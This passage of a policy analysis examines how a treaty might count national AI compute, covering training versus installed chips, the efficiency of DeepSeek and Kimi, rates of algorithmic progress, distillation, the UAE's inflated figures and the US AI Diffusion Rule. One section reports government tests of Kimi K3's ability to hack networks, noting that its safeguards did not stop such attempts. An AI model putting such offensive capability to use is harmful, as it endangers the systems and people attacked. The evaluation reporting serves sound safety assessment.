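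Excluding inference would change the relative sizes of developers' compute totals. With the 2025 divisions given above, OpenAI's total would fall from 1.74 million H100e to about 870,000 and Anthropic's from 1.19 million to about 720,000, reducing OpenAI's lead from 46% to 21%. If the two companies were in different states, the state with OpenAI would have an obvious reason to favor excluding inference.

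Excluding inference chips from the count seems impractical, at least for now, because operators can switch chips between inference and training. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". A state could declare a million H100e as inference chips in January and train a frontier model on them in March. Inspectors would need continuous access to the operators' records to notice the switch, but it would not affect a count of all the chips.

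### Three accounting rules

Negotiators could count only training compute, all installed chips, or only the chips in large clusters (groups of connected chips big enough for frontier training). Under the third rule, inference counts only if it runs in a large cluster. The table applies the three rules to several cases, using a large-cluster threshold of 2,000 H100e, close to ChinaTalk's limit of 2,000 chips.

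| Case | Training only | Whole stock | Stock in large clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI replaces GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 | A smaller final run | About 4.5 times the chips in a year | An increase, if the new chips are in large clusters |
| 1,000 agents attack another company (hypothetical) | No new training run | About 450 H100e, with no sign of their use | The same, but only if they run in a large cluster |
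| A state has 20 separate sites of 1,500 H100e, running a downloaded model | Nothing | 30,000 H100e | Nothing |
| A state completes a 160,000 H100e cluster and uses it only to serve customers | Nothing | 160,000 H100e | 160,000 H100e |
| China in late 2026, from ChinaTalk's November figures | Whatever its developers disclose or others can estimate | 5.5–6 million H100e | About 3.6 million H100e |

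A rule that counts only training compute is the narrowest option, and a treaty would have to define what training includes. Counting only final training runs would have covered 7% of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending. Including experiments and other research would have raised the share to 74%, but developers would then have to report thousands of small jobs, which outsiders would have little chance of checking.

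The whole stock of installed AI chips is the hardest of the three measures to evade by relabelling or rearranging chips. It is also the least selective, since more than half of the chips it counts may have nothing to do with the leading laboratories. It would suit a treaty focused mainly on how many AI systems a state could run at once.

The large-cluster rule looks better for a treaty about who can build the next frontier model. It would count capacity before anyone used it and leave out most universities, hospitals and small firms. It would cut China's total by around two fifths. Large sites are also the easiest to find by satellite.

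Its results depend on the threshold, however. Suppose negotiators set it at 160,000 H100e at one site, enough to repeat Grok 4's training in three months. On Epoch's figures, the rule would register Colossus 2 in Memphis and Nusajaya in Malaysia, but neither campus in Inner Mongolia. A developer might also train one model across several connected sites, each below the threshold, so the treaty would need something like the American rule on linked data centres.

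Growth in inference could weaken the large-cluster rule further. Ord expects that if developers rapidly increase inference after release, they will have less need for power-intensive data centres, because copies of a model that answer different users don't have to be in the same place. More of a state's AI capacity could then be in small installations, which the rule excludes and satellites are likely to miss.

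## DeepSeek and Kimi: strong models from less compute

None of these accounting rules would measure danger well if developers could build strong models with far less compute than their rivals. The Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to do this in December 2024 with V3, which performed about as well as the leading American models after a fairly small training run.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion on each token. DeepSeek (2024) trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

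6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before DeepSeek-V3, took almost twelve times as much compute to train. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat the other downloadable models and came close to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was behind both on factual questions in English and slightly behind Claude on software engineering, but led in mathematics. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, also places V3 above Llama 3.1 and level with the two American models. A treaty requiring registration of training runs above 10^25 FLOP would have covered Llama 3.1 405B but not V3.

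The compute figure seems sound. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP from the model's dimensions, using its own formulas. DeepSeek also reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. To do 3.3 × 10^24 operations in that time, each chip must have averaged about 330 trillion a second, a third of its 16-bit peak, which is normal for a large run. DeepSeek did much of the work at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high, but 17% of that peak is still plausible for an H800.

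### What the six million dollars left out

DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.576 million by multiplying the chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The figure became famous in January 2025, when Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, as 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* recounts. Many people compared it with the entire budgets of American laboratories, which the blogger Zvi, in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, likens to comparing what one company spent on apples with what another spent on food.

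DeepSeek's report says that the cost excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out the training of R1, another DeepSeek model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning. If the final run took the same share of research compute as at MiniMax and Z.ai, between 12% and 23%, the compute for developing V3 cost $25–45 million. That would be roughly 1.5 to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or somewhat less if chips were idle more often during experiments. V3 might therefore have passed a 10^25 FLOP threshold if the treaty had counted experiments as well as final runs.

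### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released a stronger model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. *Kimi K3*, the company's description of the model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion in use on each token. At that size, each trillion training tokens would take about 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Assuming Moonshot used 15 to 50 trillion tokens, the total was 0.9 to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would have taken 160 trillion tokens, eleven times as many as V3 used. This estimate omits the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, so the true total could be considerably higher, but K3 probably stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

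Even so, K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By September newer models had pushed it down to ninth, according to Associated Press' *China Closes the Technology Gap With the US* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* gives more recent scores of 47 for K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, though Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime.

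Government testers found K3 clearly weaker at hacking than the leading American models. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the results in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models try to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released a month before K3, reached step 11.

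K3 scored lower than the American models, but it still completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once somebody gives it initial access, although the simulated network had no active defenders, so the test may overstate its ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions, so K3 might be the more useful hacking tool for an ordinary user.

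Anyone can also download K3. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that running it takes at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, while Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists a set-up with 64 or more. Both are far below the 758 H100s at which the American rule on remote access starts to apply, so a state could run K3 with too few chips to affect any national ranking.

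### How far behind?

Estimates of how far Chinese models lag differ by several months. CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another 2026 model, was about eight months behind the American leaders and close to GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek had compared it with the newer GPT-5.4. CAISI believes the gap is growing, while UK AISI believes it is shrinking, at least for models that anyone can download. UK AISI found that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

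The choice of test may explain part of the disagreement. Håvard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with published questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that he suspects Chinese developers teach to the test, perhaps without meaning to. Epoch AI puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14, on an index that combines many tests. Every model that topped the index in that period was American.

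A lag of about seven months is short, given how much less compute the Chinese developers have. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

### How fast efficiency rises

If algorithmic efficiency, the capability obtained per FLOP, rises by a factor g every year, a capability that needs C FLOP today will need

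C / g^t

after t years. Researchers disagree widely about g. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, put it at about 3. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models and tests on a common scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. Their estimate is about 6, with a range from 1, which would mean no progress at all, to 50.

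The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, reports much higher rates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Its analyst took models that reached a given score on the Artificial Analysis index and fitted a line to their training compute over time, then repeated this for other scores. The median slope gives a 16-fold efficiency gain a year, and an average weighted by the analyst's confidence in each slope gives 60-fold. The analyst expects about 20-fold for the coming year.

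These estimates measure somewhat different things. MIRI's figures are for matching a capability that already exists, so they include what followers gain from distillation and from knowing which methods worked. Studies of how well a model predicts text leave out much of this gain, as well as the improvements developers make after the main training. But test scores can rise because developers train for the test or because its questions have leaked into the training data. MIRI's rates therefore probably overstate the improvement in methods, and a rate of 3 is probably too low for catching up.

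Comparing two models gives an unreliable estimate of how fast training efficiency improves. V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute 21 months later, a gain of roughly threefold a year. This is probably a minimum, because V3 matched GPT-4o, a later and better model than GPT-4. But V3 also used less than a tenth of Llama 3.1's compute after only five months, and even a 60-fold yearly gain would reduce the compute needed by a factor of just 5.5 in that time, so Meta had presumably trained Llama less efficiently than was already possible.

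Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten. Most of the improvement may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that two of the most important advances saved much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. These were the move to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data.

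Suppose that a model's errors shrink in proportion to C^–a, where C is the compute used, and that a new method raises the exponent *a* by 10%. If the old and new methods perform equally well at 10^20 FLOP, the old one would need twice the compute to match the new one's results at 10^23 FLOP, and four times the compute at 10^26. Two researchers could therefore study the same method and report different rates of efficiency gain because they examined models of different sizes. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that developers who kept increasing their compute became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while small developers gained far less.

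### A fixed line of 10^26 FLOP

The table applies four of these rates to a capability that needs exactly 10^26 FLOP when the treaty is signed. The last column uses the earlier assumptions of 40% utilisation and a 90-day run.

| Yearly gain | Needed after one year (FLOP) | Needed after two years (FLOP) | Chips needed after two years (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
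| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 125 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 9 |

The run initially needs 32,000 H100e. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a developer could reproduce the capability two years later with a ninth as many. The 60-fold row implies that nine H100e would be enough after two years. This is hard to believe, because catching up gets harder once the easy savings are gone and because very small runs benefit less from methods that work best at scale.

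Epoch AI's projections showed that more models exceed a fixed compute threshold every year as the industry grows. As training becomes more efficient, the threshold also misses more models with the capability that led negotiators to set it. They could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would add many more training runs, most of them probably harmless.

Adjusting compute for efficiency, as advocates of "effective compute" suggest, would require agreement on g. With the range of 1 to 50 from Ho and colleagues, the correction after two years could be anything from 1 to 2,500. A limit on compute might also change g. Gundlach and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to slow if developers cannot run the large experiments that reveal which methods work at scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation of their result, that researchers have found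 methods suited to large runs because they had more and more compute. If so, a treaty that capped compute could lead them to look for methods that work with little of it.

### Does rank survive?

Rising efficiency helps the developers with the most compute too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects. Through the access effect, more developers can afford a given level of performance. Through the performance effect, each developer gets better performance from the same budget. They describe performance as a function of compute,

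p = f(b),

where b is the compute budget and f rises over time for every budget. If one developer has a larger budget than another and both use the same methods, it has the better model before the improvement and also after it. A state's share of the world's compute does not change either. A ranking by compute could then remain correct for years while every fixed threshold became obsolete.

The argument holds only if performance has not reached a ceiling, because followers catch up once leaders have nothing left to gain. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute now brings almost no advantage there. Some dangerous abilities may have a similar ceiling. If a model can already give a novice everything needed to make a weapon, a better model adds little. The argument also requires developers to have equal access to new methods. The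 leaders' advantage grows if they keep their methods secret or if the best methods mainly benefit large training runs.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that models trained with little compute, which it calls "meek", will eventually catch up with the frontier as long as some progress is shared, although secret methods could slow this considerably. The ranking of states could then stay the same while the differences between them became too small to justify different duties.

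A correct ranking would also not show that the states at the bottom are safe. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect dangerous capabilities to appear first among the developers with the most compute and then spread. If a state's developers had a hundredth of the leader's compute and never got more, they would still match the leader's present capabilities in about four years with efficiency rising threefold a year, or in about two and a half years with efficiency rising sixfold. A treaty that assigned duties by share of compute would still give that state about a hundredth of the leader's duties, even if those capabilities were what had alarmed the negotiators.

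### Sixteen times the compute, seven months ahead

The United States and China are a test case for the argument about rank. The Institute for Progress estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in compute gives the United States a 13-month lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains the method. The Institute compared the compute of each country's leading laboratories, including what the Chinese ones rent abroad, and estimated the lead from how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. Allowing for distillation cuts the lead to 6.5 months, close to the seven-month average that Epoch measured.

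A rough calculation supports the 13 months. If both sides expand at the same pace, then

lag in years = log(compute ratio) / log(yearly growth in effective compute).

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year. If efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a 16-fold compute disadvantage means a lag of about 12 months. The lag falls to about 10 months if efficiency grows sixfold a year, and to just under 8 if it grows 16-fold. That last figure would nearly match the measured lag without a separate allowance for distillation, but MIRI's rates already include what followers learn from leaders.

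The lag depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, so even large changes in compute alter it only modestly. At 15-fold annual growth, cutting the American advantage from 16-fold to eightfold would shorten the lead by only about three months. Duties based on the lag in months would therefore differ much less between the two countries than duties proportional to compute.

Of these two states, the one with far more compute has had the best model continuously since 2023. This is only a small test of whether compute ranks states correctly, because it covers one pair with a very large difference between them. Compute predicts the order of companies less well. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above every model from Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, although each of those companies had far more compute. Compute could easily rank two states in the wrong order if one had only two or three times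 as much as the other.

### What distillation adds

The agreement between the 6.5-month figure and Epoch's seven months would be stronger evidence if we knew more about the effect of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. ChinaTalk describes the evidence behind the Institute's estimate as useful but scarce. Distillation is an old technique, and Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, cites a 2015 paper on it by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised distillation, which companies use to make smaller versions of large models, from adversarial distillation, which often breaks the terms of service of the stronger model's developer.

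Distillation saves compute because the model in training, known as the student, learns from another model's outputs and can skip much of the trial and error behind them. Techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, now use more than half of American laboratories' computing resources, up from 5% in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

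Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale with its Claude models. *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, by Wildeford and Bearman, describes Anthropic's first disclosure, which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months.

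Hardly any of this would appear in China's compute figures. If each of the 180 million messages contained 5,000 tokens (an illustrative assumption), training a model of Kimi K3's size on all of them once would take about 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of a 10^26 run. At the rate that Corvino assumed for China, generating the text would have taken Anthropic's chips about 1.1 million H100e-hours, or about 500 H100e running for three months. Those chips count towards the American total unless the attribution rule treats the Chinese customers as users. CNAS (2026) also points out that distillation frees Chinese developers' limited compute for other work.

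Some sources doubt that copying explains so much. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique, and Chinese officials have defended it in similar terms. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which relays a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, cautions that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, also credits Chinese talent and loopholes in export controls.

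Another explanation is that Chinese developers use compute more efficiently. Chan told a US House committee that limited compute and capital had helped turn China's industry towards efficiency. ChinaTalk doubts that this explains the short lag, because laboratories with more compute can run more experiments and American developers can adopt China's best ideas too. It prefers to call the followers' advantage "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. Besides distilling, a follower can copy proven methods, buy last year's training data cheaply or steal a model. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that followers gain more than 6.5 months. It also thinks the American lead is about two months longer than Epoch's figure, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

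A follower that depends on distilling the leaders' models has difficulty overtaking them, which supports the argument about rank. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* relays Chinese press reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought distillation could close the gap but rarely reverse it.

How well compute predicts capability therefore depends on how easily developers can copy one another. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the defences could increase the Chinese lag to nine months. If they held, the lag should move towards the 12 or 13 months that compute alone implies. A treaty's compute figures would then be a better guide to what each state could build,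 though not to what it could run, as long as developers kept publishing models like Kimi K3.

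## The United Arab Emirates: totals, per person and per unit of GDP

A national compute figure can mislead if it includes data centres that do not exist yet. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranks the United Arab Emirates second, with 23.1 million H100e, and China seventh, with 400,000. These figures would give the UAE, a country of about 11 million people, 58 times as much AI compute as China. The ten countries in the ranking total 79 million H100e, but chipmakers had sold only about 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025.

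### Data centres that nobody has built

TRG, a data-centre company, took its figures from Epoch's list of AI supercomputers, which includes planned as well as operating sites. TRG used 746 entries, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* bases its national shares on 470.

Two planned projects in Epoch AI's table account for almost all of the Emirati total. One is a 5-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi, listed at 20 million H100e in 2030. The other is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI, listed at 2.5 million in 2029. Stargate is part of the campus, so TRG probably counted it twice. Both figures are very rough, according to the table's notes, because they are based on the announced power and the expected completion date. The campus figure works out at 4,000 H100e per megawatt, more than three times the figure for Colossus 2, so the estimate must be based on much more efficient chips.

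The other countries in the ranking have the same problem. The table below compares TRG's totals with the largest planned entries on Epoch's list, in millions of H100e.

| Country | TRG's total | Largest planned entries | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 | 22.5 | 0.6 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| South Korea | 5.1 | 5.1 | almost none |
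| France | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost none |
| India | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

South Korea ranks fourth only because of a single proposed data centre. About half of the American total is a rumoured Meta campus that Epoch labels "Unlikely". The rest of each country's total probably also includes some smaller planned sites.

China gained nothing from the inclusion of planned clusters, because none of the largest is Chinese. The list also misses most of the chips China already has. ChinaTalk's April estimate of 2.8 million H100e, which includes rented chips, is seven times TRG's figure. China ranks second in Epoch's own summary, which covers only operating clusters. Federal Reserve staff used the same data but avoided mixing planned and operating clusters by charting them separately.

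TRG's article gives the Emirates 188,000 AI chips, which suggests an error, because each chip would have to equal 123 H100s and one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips equals only about 2.5. The Croatian magazine Mreža nevertheless reported in *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi?* that the ten countries control computing power equal to 79 million H100s. It suggested that China's total was low because of older hardware or slower adoption.

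### What operates in the Emirates

The Stargate cluster seems to have no chips running yet. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 23 November 2026, still lists it as under construction. Epoch AI's satellite assessment gives it 0 H100e and 0 megawatts, with two buildings partly finished, though the image may be a few months old. An executive of the developer, Khazna, said in August that both buildings were enclosed and that customers would receive capacity before the end of the year (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026).

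The schedule has already slipped. At the end of 2025 the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, promised the first 200 megawatts for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). Plans for the whole campus are even less certain. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) carries a later Reuters report that the government was revising the project. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) describes the new plan as a network of smaller sites, some of them underground. Analysts would find such sites harder to measure from satellite images, and a count based on deliveries would still include any chips destroyed in an attack.

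In November 2025 the United States allowed G42, the Abu Dhabi technology company that owns Khazna, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). The full 35,000 would equal about 90,000 H100e and, at Colossus 2's power per chip, use about 75 of the first 200 megawatts. The Emirati ambassador to Washington announced in May that the first batch had been delivered (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026).

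Nobody seems to have published a good total for the chips already operating in the country, but electricity use gives a rough one. The National cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that Emirati data centres used about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 340 megawatts. Suppose that a third of this went to AI, that AI sites drew 70% of their capacity, and that each megawatt of capacity supported 800 to 1,200 H100e, as at the American sites compared earlier. Then

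340 × (1/3) / 0.7 × (800 to 1,200) ≈ 130,000 to 195,000 H100e.

The calculation ignores cooling, so the true figure may be lower. Even if every data centre in the country had contained only AI chips, the total would have been under 600,000. A working figure of 150,000 H100e is less than 1% of TRG's.

As in Johor, which country these chips count towards depends on the attribution rule. Epoch AI believes that G42 will own the Stargate chips and OpenAI will use them, so the cluster would be Emirati by location and ownership but American by use. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also have data centres in the country, according to Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), and a count by owner would assign their chips to the United States.

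### Planned capacity needs its own date

Planned sites matter to negotiators because a treaty's duties may last for decades. The Emirates are building a 1-gigawatt gas plant specifically to supply data centres, which is better evidence of intent than an announcement. But future capacity should be listed in a separate column, as Epoch AI does in its ranking of the largest data centres.

A planned site should also be compared with the world stock expected when it opens. Epoch AI now projects that Stargate UAE will have about 2 million H100e in the first quarter of 2028. If the world stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will be around 150 million H100e by then, and Stargate's share will be a little over 1%. Compared with the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, Stargate's share would be 10%, as much as China's.

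A treaty that assigned duties by announced capacity would also be easy to manipulate, because a government could cancel its announcements before signing and revive them afterwards.

### The same stock on three scales

Multiplying a world stock of 20 million H100e by Epoch AI's estimated national shares, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, gives those countries' totals. India's share of 1.6% is less well documented and comes from an explainer on chips and electricity by the Hindi-language outlet ABP Live. The Emirati figure is the working estimate above. Populations and GDP are rounded 2025 figures, with GDP at market exchange rates.

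| State | Population | GDP | Total H100e | H100e per 1,000 people | H100e per $1 billion of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 342 million | $30.6 trillion | 14.4 million | 42 | 470 |
| China | 1,405 million | $19.4 trillion | 2.0 million | 1.4 | 100 |
| India | 1,460 million | $4.1 trillion | 320,000 | 0.2 | 80 |
| United Arab Emirates | 11.3 million | $0.57 trillion | 150,000 | 13 | 260 |

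The United States has about 7 times as much compute as China in total, 30 times as much per person and 5 times as much per dollar of GDP. The per-person ratio is higher than the total because China has 4.1 times as many people, and the per-dollar ratio is lower because the American economy is 1.6 times as large as China's. If rented chips are included for China, using ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100e, the three ratios fall to about 5, 21 and 3.

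The Emirates rank last of the four in total but second per person and per unit of GDP. Their compute per person is about nine times China's, although their total is less than a tenth of China's.

### Why danger follows the total

Suppose a developer trains a dangerous model on 100,000 H100e. The chips add about 9 H100e per 1,000 people to the national figure if they are in Abu Dhabi, but only 0.07 if they are in Mumbai. Someone in Brazil faces the same danger in either case, because the harm a model can do abroad does not depend on the population of the country where it was trained. A treaty that measured contribution to risk per person would treat the cluster in Abu Dhabi as about 130 times as serious as the same cluster in Mumbai.

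Dividing by GDP creates a similar error. If India's economy doubled while its stock of chips stayed the same, its chips per unit of GDP would halve, but its developers could still train the same models.

Totals also have a weakness, because they depend on borders. If the European Union joined a treaty as one party, its combined total might exceed a threshold that no member state would reach alone. An average per person or per dollar would be much less sensitive to such a merger. Negotiators can address the problem with totals by defining in the treaty who counts as a party, but a per-person measure would remain a poor guide to danger wherever they drew the borders.

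### Equal claims and the Montreal Protocol

The argument for per-person figures is about fairness. If AI is valuable and a treaty limits the world's supply, people in India can argue that they have as strong a claim to it as Americans do. Dividing 20 million H100e equally among the world's 8.2 billion people would give about 2.4 per 1,000. India could then have 3.6 million, about eleven times its present stock, and China 3.4 million. The United States would have to give up 94% of its chips, and the Emirates more than 80%.

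Few governments with many chips would sign that, but a treaty can give a per-person figure a smaller role. Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer, let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kg per person a year of the main controlled substances. The treaty weighted each substance by its effect on the ozone layer, much as H100e weights chips by their speed.

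The Montreal Protocol used its threshold of 0.3 kg per person only to decide which developing countries got more time to make cuts. The cuts were percentages of a country's own past consumption, so large consumers had to eliminate more tonnes than small ones. This was sensible, because a per-person threshold can permit very large totals. China and India together had about 1.9 billion people in 1987 and could have consumed 570,000 tonnes a year without exceeding it.

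The same would happen with chips. With a line at 5 H100e per 1,000 people, India could acquire 7.3 million H100e before losing its special status, enough for more than 200 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP. The Emirates would already be over the line with 150,000. A fixed line would also go out of date quickly because the stock of AI chips is growing, whereas the Montreal negotiators wanted consumption to fall. At 2.6-fold annual growth, the world average would rise from 2.4 to 5 H100e per 1,000 people in about nine months.

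Chips per resident are also a doubtful measure of access to AI. Someone in Mumbai can use a model that runs in Texas, and the Emirati ambassador has said that the Abu Dhabi campus could "serve roughly half the world's population". Dividing the campus's chips by the country's 11 million residents would be a poor guide to who benefits. Data centres in India have more computing capacity than local customers use, even at subsidised rates, according to Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*. Negotiators who wanted to share access fairly would do better to measure how much people use AI.

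### Commitment and ability to pay

Compute per dollar of GDP shows how heavily an economy is committed to AI. At 260 H100e per billion dollars, the Emirates have put far more of their economy into chips than China has, and completing Stargate would raise the figure further. This measure could help a treaty body decide which states need time to adjust to a limit, since the same percentage cut would probably hurt a heavily committed economy more. It might also draw attention to a government diverting unusual resources to AI. But comparisons between countries depend on how economists measure GDP. Adjusting for differences in prices raises China's GDP to about $41 trillion, and the American lead over China in compute per dollar of GDP grows from 5 to 1 to nearly 10 to 1.

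GDP by itself indicates how much a state can afford to pay. If the four states in the table shared the cost of an inspectorate, their shares under the two approaches would be as follows.

| State | Share by GDP | Share by compute |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 56% | 85% |
| China | 35% | 12% |
| India | 8% | 2% |
| United Arab Emirates | 1% | 1% |

China and India would prefer payments to be based on compute, on the principle that whoever creates a danger should pay for controlling it. The United States would prefer them to be based on GDP. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries without Article 5 status pay into a fund on the United Nations scale of contributions, which depends mainly on national income, so the amounts do not depend on the 0.3 kg line. But Article 5 status also exempts countries from paying, and the Emirates have that status despite a GDP per person of about $50,000.

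Dividing the costs of an AI treaty according to GDP is practical because governments already publish GDP for other reasons, whereas a charge on every declared chip would give them one more reason to declare fewer chips.

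## The US AI Diffusion Rule: fixed lists and recalculated shares

In January 2025 the United States came closer than any other government has to sorting all states by compute. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put every country into one of three groups and capped the number of advanced AI chips that BIS would license for each country in the middle group. The rule was an export control, not a treaty. The United States wrote it and chose the groups without any other state's agreement, and it did not limit the chips that Americans installed at home. BIS dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply, but a treaty with unequal duties would need the same parts: groups, a numerical limit, and rules for moving from one group to another.

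### Three groups

The favoured group had 18 members besides the United States: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives two criteria for membership. The government must have taken measures to stop advanced technology from being diverted, and the country must have an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further interests the country shares with the United States. The bureau attached no scores to these criteria, so a state outside the group could not work out how far it fell short.

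Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, made up the lowest group. BIS would normally refuse to license chips for them, because it had already concluded that even small quantities could help their armed forces and intelligence services.

The middle group contained the remaining states, about 150, which had nothing in common except that they belonged to neither of the other groups. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes them as ranging from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia.

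The grouping therefore reflected how far Washington trusted a state, not how much compute it already had. Compute entered the rule only through the cap. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulation, each middle-group country could receive chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. At 15,832 per H100, that is about 49,900 H100s. Malta and India had the same cap. If all 150 states had filled it, they would have bought about 7.5 million H100s, more than the world had at the end of 2024.

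### How BIS would have counted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned to add up the total processing performance (TPP) on the licences it issued for each country. Exporters had to state the total TPP of their order on the application and attach a purchase order. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) said that the bureau would publish a table of the running totals and that chips would count towards the country that hosted them.

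This is a much easier way to measure compute than counting cooling towers, but it works only for a state that controls the supply. The resulting figure is also odd, because the regulation calls the cap a "cumulative installed base" but excludes chips delivered before 2025 and deducts nothing from a country's total for chips that break or leave the country.

The count would also have left out large quantities of chips. The table converts the limits to H100s, and the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives similar round numbers.

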